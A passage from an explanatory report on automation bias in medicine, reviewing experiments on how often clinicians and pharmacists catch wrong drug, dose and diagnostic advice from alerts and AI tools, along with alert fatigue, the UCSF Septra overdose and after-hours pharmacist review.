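|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 324 | 159 (49.1%) | 50.9% | 55 |
| Working | 338 | 28 (8.3%) | 91.7% | 9 |
| Failing | 356 | 277 (77.8%) | 22.2% | 72 |

(The totals fall short of 360 because the researchers left out cases in which a planned interruption never happened.)

Without alerts, the students missed about half of the mistakes. With failing alerts they missed more than three-quarters (omission errors), even though they had the same drug reference and an explicit warning. The failing alerts also led to commission errors. Students left out the safe drug named in the false alert in 64.3% of scenarios, but left out the equivalent safe drug in only 7.4% when they had no alerts. Some mistakes also got through when the alerts worked, because students sometimes overrode a correct warning,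 for instance reasoning that the patient usually took that dose.

Wrong doses followed a slightly different pattern from the other mistakes. Per 100 scenarios, students missed about 17 wrong doses without alerts and 20 with failing ones, while missed wrong drugs rose from about 18 to 33. Perhaps dose errors were already so hard to spot unaided that failing alerts could do little further harm, or perhaps students kept checking doses even when they trusted the alerts. Lyell and colleagues did not test these raw counts for a difference, so the contrast is weak evidence.

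These figures also show roughly what share of mistakes the software must flag for alerts to reduce the total number missed. Students missed 49.1% of mistakes without alerts. With alerts, they missed 8.3% of the mistakes the software flagged and 77.8% of those it didn't. Alerts would therefore have helped these students overall if the software flagged more than about 41% of mistakes. If it flagged 90%, they would miss about 15% of all mistakes, and roughly half of those would be ones the software hadn't flagged.

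That sum leaves out the safe drugs that patients don't get because of false alerts. It also depends on students behaving the same way however accurate the software has been, which is doubtful. Lyell and colleagues point out that people rely more on highly accurate automation, so they would probably miss a larger share of its rare failures.

The participants were beginners, and only seven of the 120 reported any training in electronic prescribing. The failing alerts also combined a false warning with a missing one. Students who had just dealt with the false warning may have felt that the checking was done, and the study design can't separate that effect from the effect of the missing warning. The amiodarone alert in Boston failed only because it didn't appear, so the 77.8% may not apply to that kind of failure.

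Pharmacists with a faulty AI checker did much better, though on a narrower task. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 US pharmacists to compare a photograph of the pills in a filled vial with a reference photograph, then accept or reject the fill. A misfill can be a dose error if the vial holds the right drug in the wrong strength, but the pharmacists didn't have to judge whether a dose suited a patient.

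Each pharmacist checked 100 images alone and 100 with AI advice, and 24 in every 100 were misfills. Fifteen pharmacists saw advice on whether the pills matched in imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other 15 also saw a chart of the probabilities behind the model's prediction. The model normally identifies 98.46% of images correctly, but the researchers picked images on which it was right only 79% of the time so that there would be enough errors to study.

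| Fill and AI advice | Images per 100 | Correct decisions with plain advice | Correct decisions with uncertainty shown | Correct decisions without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfill, AI rightly rejects | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Misfill, AI wrongly approves | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| Correct fill, AI rightly approves | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Correct fill, AI wrongly rejects | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% |

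The unaided pharmacists received no advice, so their images can't be sorted by it. Their column therefore repeats one rate for all misfills and another for all correct fills.

The evidence is weak for Lester and colleagues' conclusion that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists against wrong approvals. With 15 pharmacists and two images, each group made only 30 such decisions, so 76.7% is 23 correct rejections and 83.3% is 25. A 95% interval for 23 out of 30 runs from roughly 59% to 88%, which includes the unaided rate. Both groups also saw the same two images, and a different pair might have given quite different results.

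The estimated benefit of correct advice is based on many more decisions. Across both kinds of misfill, pharmacists caught about 21.7 of every 24 with plain advice, compared with 19.5 without AI. Some of that gain could come from the pictures, which were different in the half of the experiment without AI. The AI's false alarms also led to errors. When the AI told pharmacists to reject a good fill, those with plain advice did so about 19% of the time, whereas pharmacists working alone rejected about 5% of good fills. However, a needless rejection usually leads to a second look, while a wrongly approved fill can reach the patient.

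### Software that proposes a dose

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward in London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw an AI recommendation and chose again. Sepsis has no agreed right dose, so the researchers made their wrong recommendations extreme.

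The researchers then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. This question separated doses that a doctor merely disliked from doses that seemed dangerous. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system, and two of every six were severe under- or overdoses. One was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and already had high blood pressure.

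Across 228 trials, the doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%, 95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and about 44 of the 152 safe ones (29%). Roughly two in five of their stops were unnecessary by the researchers' definition, though "unnecessary" may be too strong for sepsis, where a doctor can reasonably prefer another dose.

The abstract gives a catch rate of 92%, but that figure includes doctors who would have let the unsafe dose through but had asked for a senior opinion. A senior doctor would probably have stopped most of these doses, as Festor and colleagues assume, but the simulation didn't include one to test this. Doctors also asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any AI recommendation and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one, so some of the requests reflected general uncertainty about the patient more than concern about the AI.

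Junior doctors, those with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations, and senior doctors stopped 83%. These rates can't average to the overall 83%, so one of the published figures is probably slightly off. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Counting those requests, junior doctors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations and senior doctors 91%. Neither the difference between 79% and 83% nor the one between 94% and 91% was statistically significant.

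Each doctor had two unsafe cases. In one of them, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Most doctors kept to their decision, but two junior doctors who had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation then agreed to let it go ahead.

A doctor can refuse an extreme dose and still prescribe something closer to it than they had first chosen. After an unsafe recommendation, doctors changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 µg/kg per minute, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. The unsafe recommendations were further from the doctors' initial doses, so there was more room to change them. The doctors most influenced by the unsafe recommendations tended to be those who asked for help.

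Nagendran and colleagues had measured this influence earlier, using real suggestions from the AI Clinician. They had 86 intensive care doctors work through 16 patient records on a screen, the first four as practice. For each patient, the doctors saw either the record alone or the record with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's suggested dose, or that dose with the five patient features that contributed most to it. The researchers then compared the doses doctors chose for the same patient under different conditions.

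With the plain AI suggestion, doses differed from the unaided ones by an average of 90 mL of fluid an hour (more than two litres a day) and 0.05 µg/kg of vasopressor per minute. Adding the explanation made almost no difference, with shifts of 85 mL and 0.05 µg/kg. Showing other doctors' doses produced shifts of 70 mL and 0.04 µg/kg, neither statistically significant. If a 70 mL difference can arise by chance, part of the 90 mL is presumably ordinary disagreement between doctors too.

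None of this gives a catch rate, because nobody had labelled the AI Clinician's suggestions right or wrong, and doctors who moved towards a suggestion may have been right to do so. The experiment does suggest that scepticism about AI doesn't reliably predict which doctors will resist its suggestions, since their attitudes to AI had no significant association with how closely they followed it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports a similar result in a different task. Most physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was.

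In difficult cases, doctors may not be able to recognise a poor dose when software recommends one, because they might have chosen a second-best dose themselves. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) covers 228 physicians who made treatment decisions for complex sepsis patients in late 2025. Five sepsis experts had scored every option in advance. Without AI advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions, or 47.1%. In a typical case, their choices were spread across about eight of the 14 to 16 available options.

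### Wrong answers from a language model

The clearest trial of deliberately wrong LLM advice was published in *NEJM AI* and tested diagnosis, not dosing. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol. The trial recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional resources and recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024.

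Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors in three of the six cases and put the flawed cases in random order so that no pattern would reveal them. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and identifiable by a trained doctor.

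The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average reasoning score of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Physicians got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, and the gap after adjustment was 18.3 points.

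These averages probably understate how much a flawed answer affected the physicians who read it. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Half of the cases in the flawed group contained no planted error. If the averages cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the unaltered ones, the gap on the altered cases would be about twice the average gap.

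The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes that comparison, but for a predictive model, not an LLM. Clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure were right 62% of the time on their own and 50% when they saw inaccurate predictions.

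A later experiment comes closer to measuring how often physicians catch an LLM's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions first without help and then with an LLM's answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been right and the LLM was wrong, they kept the right answer 64.6% of the time (interval 51.0% to 78.4%) and switched to a wrong one in the remaining cases.

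Physicians resisted 92% of wrong answers that came without a citation, but only 35% of those that came with one. They also accepted correct advice more often when it had a citation, so citations helped on balance if the LLM was usually right. If the result carries over to dosing, a wrong dose from OpenEvidence, which cites references, could be harder to catch than the same dose from a chatbot that cites nothing.

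### The five main experiments compared

| Experiment | Reviewers | Error to catch | Result without AI or alerts | Result with faulty advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students | A wrong drug, dose or combination in a simulated order | 50.9% caught | 22.2% caught |
| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive care doctors | An extreme dose of fluid or vasopressor | No comparable rate | 83% stopped; 92% with requests for senior help |
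| Lester and colleagues | 30 pharmacists | Pills that did not match a reference image | 81.2% caught | 76.7% caught with plain advice; 83.3% with uncertainty shown |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 86 intensive care doctors | None planted | Baseline doses | No catch rate; doses differed by 90 mL an hour and 0.05 µg/kg per minute |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians trained in AI | Subtle errors in diagnostic advice | No unaided group | No catch rate; 76.1% right on the leading diagnosis, against 90.5% with sound advice |

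These numbers should not be averaged, because stopping an extreme infusion, removing a drug from an order and rejecting a photograph are different acts, and a diagnosis score isn't a catch rate. None of the five experiments had pharmacists decide whether an AI-recommended dose was wrong for a particular patient, which is the central task of order verification. The study by Lyell and colleagues comes closest to ordinary prescribing, but it involved students and rule-based alerts.

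### Why the rates differ

The size of the error is probably a large part of the explanation. Festor and colleagues chose doses that most intensive care doctors would find inappropriate, and acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of recommendations that doctors stopped. Qazi's team made their errors subtle. A doctor who refuses ten times the usual dose might well approve one that is 40% too high. None of the five teams varied the size of a dose error while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell from their results how quickly the catch rate falls as errors get smaller. The child's 660 mg dose was 2.2 times the correct amount, which falls in the untested range between subtle and obvious errors.

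Expertise helps, but how much it helps varies widely between tasks. The largest effect of expertise comes from a study outside prescribing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

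In intensive care the differences were much smaller. Festor and colleagues found a gap of four points between juniors and seniors, too small to distinguish from chance in 76 trials. In the earlier experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, years of experience had almost no relation to how closely doctors followed the AI. The correlation was 0.001 for fluid and −0.086 for vasopressor, and even the latter would explain less than 1% of the variation.

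Familiarity with the task may matter more than years in practice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot experiment, mostly with nurses, in which participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI when classifying skin images. The dermatologists were working in their own specialty, but doctors who ask an AI about a drug are often working outside theirs.

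Nearly all of these participants had some warning that the software could be wrong. Lyell's students knew the alerts were fallible, and Festor's doctors knew nobody had tested the AI on patients before treatment. Qazi's physicians had spent 20 hours learning about LLMs. The students still missed 77.8% of the mistakes the alerts failed to flag, so a general warning is not enough by itself. It may still have helped a little, but these experiments couldn't measure that because they had no comparison group without a warning.

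In some experiments, the researchers also built up trust first. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and every doctor in the simulated ward began with a safe recommendation. This is reasonable, since a real hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that failed on its first day. But a few good results don't reproduce the effect of months of them, so the experiments may underestimate how much people come to rely on a tool they use every shift.

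The effect of review time is harder to judge. Doctors in the simulated ward had about seven minutes per patient and no pressure to finish, which presumably helped. Physicians in Qazi's study averaged 12.5 minutes per case and still did worse with flawed advice, so more time doesn't guarantee a good check. Doctors in the on-screen sepsis experiment took about 80 seconds per case. These tasks differ too much for a comparison of speed and accuracy to mean much.

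Lyell's team tested interruptions by making students stop and calculate an unrelated dose. In the simpler cases with failing alerts, students missed 79.2% of mistakes without an interruption and 79.3% with one. This offers limited reassurance, because the half-finished order was still on the screen when the students returned, and nobody was waiting for them. Lengthening the drug list from three to eight also made no significant difference, perhaps because students already missed so many mistakes with three.

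Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they would be at work. All of Lyell's scenarios contained a mistake, and a quarter of Lester's images were misfills, whereas Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5% for community pharmacies. A participant who keeps finding errors has more reason to keep looking than a pharmacist who has approved 60 correct orders in a row.

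When errors are rare, doctors with the same catch rate also stop more safe recommendations for each unsafe one they catch. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, about the share that the AI Clinician produced when researchers compared it with recorded decisions. If doctors behaved as they did in the simulated ward, they would stop about 17 of the 20. They would also stop 29% of the 980 safe recommendations, or about 284, so about 94% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. A busy unit probably wouldn't tolerate that for long, and doctors who learned to stop fewer safe recommendations might let more unsafe ones through as well.

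## Why do trained reviewers accept wrong advice?

In most of these experiments, the reviewers had what they needed to reject the wrong advice, such as a drug reference or the patient's chart. Some accepted it anyway, for several possible reasons. Reviewers may check less because the software is checking too, or look at the right information without taking it in. They may expect errors to be so rare that searching for them seems pointless. They may have seen so many false warnings that they dismiss the true ones, or assume that somebody else has already checked. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same mistake, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

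### Less checking

The best evidence that software makes people check less comes from the prescribing experiment with 120 medical students. The system logged each time a student opened the drug reference and how long they viewed it. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed these logs for the six cases per student that had no planned interruption.

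Students who opened the reference spent 34% of their time on it when they had no alerts, 26.6% when the alerts failed and 18.2% when the alerts worked. Reading less did little harm when the alerts worked, because they named the dangerous drug. When the alerts failed, fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous drug than when they had no alerts, and those who didn't open it were more likely to prescribe the drug.

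Students who missed the mistake also spent a smaller share of their time reading (24.7%) than those who caught it (28.4%). A typical case with three drugs took 2 minutes 45 seconds, so the difference is about six seconds.

Every student worked both with and without alerts, in random order, so the alerts very probably caused the drop in reading. It is less certain that reading less caused the errors, because nobody assigned the students a reading time. A conscientious student might read more and also think harder about the patient, and the thinking might have caught the mistake. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera consider it very likely that reading less caused errors, and this is hard to dispute for students who never opened the relevant entry. But six seconds is a small difference, and it doesn't explain why students who did open the entry still made errors.

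### Looking without noticing

Across the cases without alerts, 35% of participants missed the mistake despite opening the entry that would have revealed it. With failing alerts, 46% did. A pharmacist had helped check beforehand that the entries were clear enough to identify each mistake. Psychologists call such misses inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something in plain view because they aren't paying attention to it.

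Since much of this happened without alerts, ordinary haste or inexperience is presumably part of the problem. The failing alerts may account for the extra 11 points, but the two groups aren't quite comparable, because a student who opens an entry when no alert has appeared may be more careful, or more unsure, than one who opens it because the alerts are switched off.

An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed the mistake had a lower cognitive load, meaning the task took them less mental effort, so they don't seem to have been overwhelmed. They may have skimmed the entry for confirmation that the drug was fine, without looking for evidence that it wasn't.

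Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 intensive care doctors looked in a set-up much like Festor's simulated ward. Each recommendation was either safe or unsafe and came with four explanations on a large screen: examples from the training data, the model's estimate of how its options compared, predicted mortality, and the patient features that had most influenced the recommendation.

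The doctors looked more at unsafe advice than at safe advice. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) in unsafe scenarios and 704 in safe ones. Almost all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew about 94 fixations (confidence interval 77 to 111) when the advice was unsafe and 75 (59 to 90) when it was safe, and the two intervals overlap.

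Developers hope that an explanation will help a doctor find the flaw in bad advice. These doctors didn't clearly look at the explanations more when the advice was bad, which is weak evidence against that hope. The study was too small to detect a moderate difference, and the figure for bad advice was still a quarter higher (94 versus 75). All four explanations appeared at once, so the experiment can't show whether one of them would have helped on its own. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they looked at them, so asking doctors whether explanations help is a poor way to find out.

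Relative to its size, the vital signs monitor drew the most attention, about 12.5 times what chance would produce, compared with 6.5 times for the AI screen and 1.6 times for the paper chart. That may be a good way to check an extreme vasopressor dose, since the monitor shows blood pressure. It would be a bad way to check a drug whose dose depends on kidney function, because the evidence against a dose is then more likely to be in the chart.

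Gaze is an imperfect measure of thought. How often the doctors looked at a screen did not predict how much the AI's advice changed their doses. They also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's output as when looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin (23.7 versus 12.0 times a minute). People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have been reading the AI's output less intently.

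An explanation can make bad advice more convincing. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and laypeople judged images with AI advice. In some situations, the AI's explanations did more harm than good. This fits the earlier finding that physicians accepted an LLM's wrong answers much more often when the answers came with a citation.

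Using an AI may also make people feel that they have checked. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even in cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A reviewer who stops checking once an answer feels certain could therefore stop too early when using an LLM.

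### Errors that seem too rare to look for

Reviewers who check lightly could also be making a reasonable bet. Suppose that a full, independent check takes one minute and catches every error. If one order in 50 is wrong, a pharmacist spends 50 minutes checking for each error found. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it takes 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. A pharmacist with a queue of orders will be tempted to skip the full check, and on nearly every order skipping it will do no harm.

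*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists conditions in which people are least likely to catch errors, including when they are doing several tasks at once, at the end of a shift, or using a generally reliable system. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined the first failure after a run of correct performance, when users have had no reason to doubt the system.

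Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Lyell's students did badly when the alerts failed even though every case contained a mistake. They might have become more suspicious if they had known how many mistakes they were missing.

Physicians did see the results of their decisions in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. In the first of its two experiments, 105 physicians decided whether to give a drug to 60 invented patients with an invented disease, and after each decision they saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels meant nothing, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

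The physicians gave the drug to 89.3% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 55.7% of the others. This difference alone made the labels look right, because at those rates a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover but only about 14 of the other 30. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only, and few seem to have done so. On a scale from 0 to 100, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

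In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was zero. A new group of 118 physicians gave it to 78.3% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 36.8% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

It is unclear whether poor outcomes affected these 223 physicians' trust in the AI. The researchers asked how reliable it seemed only once, at the end of the first experiment, so they had no earlier rating to compare with the average answer of 3.65 out of 5. The outcomes also weren't especially poor, since most of the treated patients recovered. Following the AI's label may also have been sensible at first, because the disease was invented and the physicians had no other information. Still, the experiments show that physicians can watch evidence against an AI's classification accumulate and not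 use it. A hospital pharmacist has even less evidence to learn from, and may never hear what happened to a patient whose dose was somewhat too high.

### Warnings that people learn to dismiss

Reviewers can also trust software too little. In alert fatigue, people see so many unhelpful warnings that they stop responding even to the ones that matter. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many overrides are correct, as with the child who needed a large dose of potassium, so a high override rate alone doesn't mean that people have stopped reading the alerts.

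Ancker's team wanted to know whether clinicians dismiss alerts because they get too many at once or because they grow used to them over time. The team analysed records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as notices that a vaccine was due, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

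Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Someone who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit would accept 14% with four and about 10% with five. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The researchers followed six new reminders from their launch and found no pattern of declining acceptance, so familiarity alone doesn't seem to have been the problem.

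The results for drug alerts are much less clear. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further. Nearly a third of the drug alerts were repeats. Clinicians who received more repeats accepted fewer alerts, but this association was not statistically significant after adjusting for other factors. Ancker and colleagues excluded all other types of drug alert, which would include any dose warnings, because clinicians overrode so many of them.

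The study can't distinguish a careless dismissal from a sound one either, because nobody judged whether each alert was right. Some dismissals may be due more to timing than fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant said they open a chart with a specific goal, and an alert about something else is not a priority at that moment. Some participants reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

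Alert fatigue and automation bias can affect the same person at the same time. A pharmacist may dismiss most alerts as noise and still assume a dose is safe when no alert appears. Adding more alerts could make both problems worse if the pharmacist reads each one less carefully but feels more reassured when there is none.

### Does a heavier workload make it worse?

Researchers disagree about how much being busy contributes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments from several fields and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this theory, a pharmacist who is answering the phone and preparing an infusion will give less attention to whatever the software appears to be handling.

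*Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), found automation bias in people who had only one task. These tasks usually involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice was hard to verify. Comparing pills with a photograph takes a single look, whereas checking a dose for a patient with failing kidneys takes the patient's weight, several days of creatinine results, a formula and the drug's dose limits. If people accept wrong advice because it is hard to verify, even a pharmacist with a free hour might accept a wrong dose. The review's evidence is patchy, because few of its studies tested whether wrong advice led to significantly more errors than no advice.

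The two views may be compatible. Another review, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), lists workload, task complexity and time pressure among the factors that influence over-reliance.

The null results for interruptions and longer drug lists in the 2017 prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues seem to contradict both, but the tests were probably too mild. The complex cases contained 17 pieces of information and the simple ones six, yet without alerts students missed 48.3% of mistakes in the complex cases and 45.8% in the simple ones. Because the extra information hardly made the task harder, the experiment could not show much about the effect of difficulty. Students also had no time limit.

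The reading logs suggest that students checked each drug less thoroughly in the longer cases. The share of time they spent on the drug reference fell from 33.6% with three drugs to 19.5% with eight. Based on the typical time per case, that is roughly 18 seconds of reading per drug in the short cases and 8 seconds in the long ones. But students didn't miss more mistakes in the long cases. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that both kinds of case may already have been complex enough to cause over-reliance.

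The students' low cognitive load also seems to contradict Lyell and Coiera's review, which associates automation bias with high load. Both findings could hold if the measure reflected how hard a student worked rather than how much the case demanded, because a student who stops checking will find almost any case easy.

Ancker's team found no link between workload and alert acceptance, but they measured workload by the number of patients and visits per year. By that measure, a doctor who rushes through 30 patients on one day a week has a lighter workload than a colleague who sees 15 a day, five days a week. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who are short of time. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites Heudel and colleagues, who reported stronger automation bias under time pressure, in ambiguous cases and when the problem is rare. Their findings support the theory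 more strongly than the null results count against it, because neither the prescribing experiment nor Ancker's study tested time pressure.

### When each check relies on the last

In July 2013, an antibiotic dose more than 38 times too high got past a doctor, a pharmacist, a dispensing robot and a nurse at UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco. Robert Wachter, who led the hospital medicine division there, described the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* and in a series of articles, *The Overdose* (2015). The software involved was rule-based, not modern AI.

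The patient, Pablo Garcia, was 16 and had NEMO syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections. He had come in for a routine colonoscopy, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). He was due one tablet of the antibiotic Septra. The tablet contains 160 mg of the ingredient doctors use to set the dose.

In Wachter's account, a pharmacist asked a young doctor to re-enter a boy's order as 160 mg. The doctor entered 160 on a screen set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied it by the boy's weight, 38.6 kg, and produced an order for 38½ tablets. The doctor and the pharmacist both dismissed an alert about the dose, and the pharmacist approved the order. Wachter writes that alerts are so common that doctors and pharmacists learn to ignore them.

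The order then went to a $7 million robot, which packed the 38½ tablets as a single dose. According to Rough Type, a technology blog that quotes Wachter, a person packing them would almost certainly have noticed that something was wrong, but the robot had no such check.

The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had been at the hospital for ten months, and the dose seemed large to her. GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016) reports that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided not to. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed the amount, which GBH rounds to 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets. He had a grand mal seizure, according to The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) adds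 that he recovered and that the hospital's investigation found many faults in its systems.

The barcode scan could not have caught the error, because it compared the tablets with the order and the order was wrong. The pharmacist was expecting an order for 160 and got one with that number in it. Levitt had the tablets in front of her, so she was in the best position to notice, and she did. But the scan showed that the tablets matched the order, and she thought of a reason the dose might be right. The pharmacist's approval and the scan probably looked like two independent checks, although both relied on the same entry.

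PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a similar tendency for people to put in less effort or hand over responsibility when an automated system performs the same check. The UCSF case fits this description, but one case can't show how common the problem is, and people may not remember exactly what they thought during an accident.

Hospitals often defend layered checks with James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each layer of defence has holes, like a slice of cheese, and harm occurs when the holes line up. Wachter argues, in a passage from his series reprinted by Longreads, that shrinking the holes or adding overlapping layers is generally more productive than trying to eliminate human error. An extra layer helps more when its holes are in different places from those in the other layers.

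Suppose three reviewers each catch 80% of 1,000 wrong orders. If their misses are unrelated, eight orders (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%) get past all three. Now suppose 750 of the errors are easy to see and 250 are hidden, such as a wrong patient weight that makes every later calculation agree with the wrong dose. Each reviewer catches 96% of the easy errors and 32% of the hidden ones, which still averages 80%. Almost no easy errors get past all three, but about 79 hidden ones do (250 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68), roughly ten times as many as when the misses were unrelated.

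The real figure could be worse, because this example assumes that each reviewer works just as hard after a colleague has approved the order. A fourth reviewer with the same information would catch only about 25 of the remaining 79 errors. Someone who reweighed the patients could catch far more of the errors that began with a wrong weight.

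## What happens to the check at night and when staff are short?

A shortage of staff can weaken the human check in three ways. There may be nobody to review an order before the patient gets the drug, which lowers coverage. A reviewer may have more orders to get through. Or the reviewer may be tired, inexperienced or unable to reach a senior colleague. The second and third problems are more likely to lower the catch rate. A hospital can have all three on the same night, but they need different remedies, because giving pharmacists more rest doesn't help with orders that none of them review.

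No published study appears to have measured how well people review AI dose advice on different shifts or at different staffing levels. The closest evidence is about pharmacists reviewing ordinary orders and prescriptions, either with rule-based software or without software. Much of it is more than ten years old.

### When no pharmacist is on duty

Many hospital wards keep common drugs in an automated dispensing cabinet, a locked store that normally releases a drug to a nurse only after a pharmacist has approved the order. A nurse can override the lock in an emergency, or when no pharmacist is available, such as after the pharmacy closes for the night.

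Schneider (2013), in *Evaluating the impact of telepharmacy*, cites a national survey in which 37% of US hospitals had no pharmacist reviewing orders after hours in 2011. About a quarter had someone elsewhere review orders: 11.7% used an affiliated hospital, 11.1% a commercial company and 1.9% an employee working off site. Only about a third kept their own pharmacy open 24 hours a day. These figures are fifteen years old, and the share of hospitals without night review had been falling for years, so it is probably lower now. Hospitals without night review were more often small, so they presumably handled well under 37% of the country's night-time orders. The figures also don't show how many pharmacist posts are vacant today.

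Even a pharmacy that never closes may not review every order. Schneider lists emergency rooms, operating rooms, procedure areas and labour wards as places that may have no pharmacist assigned. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, US hospital inspectors expect a pharmacist to review nearly every order in advance, but they accept exceptions when waiting could harm a critically ill patient. Reviewing every order is therefore not a sensible target, and some of the unreviewed orders will be for the sickest patients.

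Schneider studied three small community hospitals in California just before and after they hired PipelineRx, a company whose pharmacists review orders remotely. Until then, nurses on the night shift took drugs from the cabinets, or a nurse supervisor fetched them from the closed pharmacy. A pharmacist reviewed the supervisor's orders the next morning, and nurses with a question could phone an on-call pharmacist at home. Morning review could stop only later doses. For example, a pharmacist who spotted a wrong antibiotic dose at 7 a.m. would be too late to stop the doses given at 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

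With remote review, pharmacist interventions while the pharmacy was closed rose from 15 to 98 a week. An intervention here can be anything from correcting a dose to answering a nurse's question.

| Intervention | Per week before | Per week after |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 1 | 14.25 |
| Frequency | 1 | 8.25 |
| Allergy | 2 | 10.75 |
| Clarifying an order | 9 | 13.25 |
| Consultation | 0 | 18.5 |
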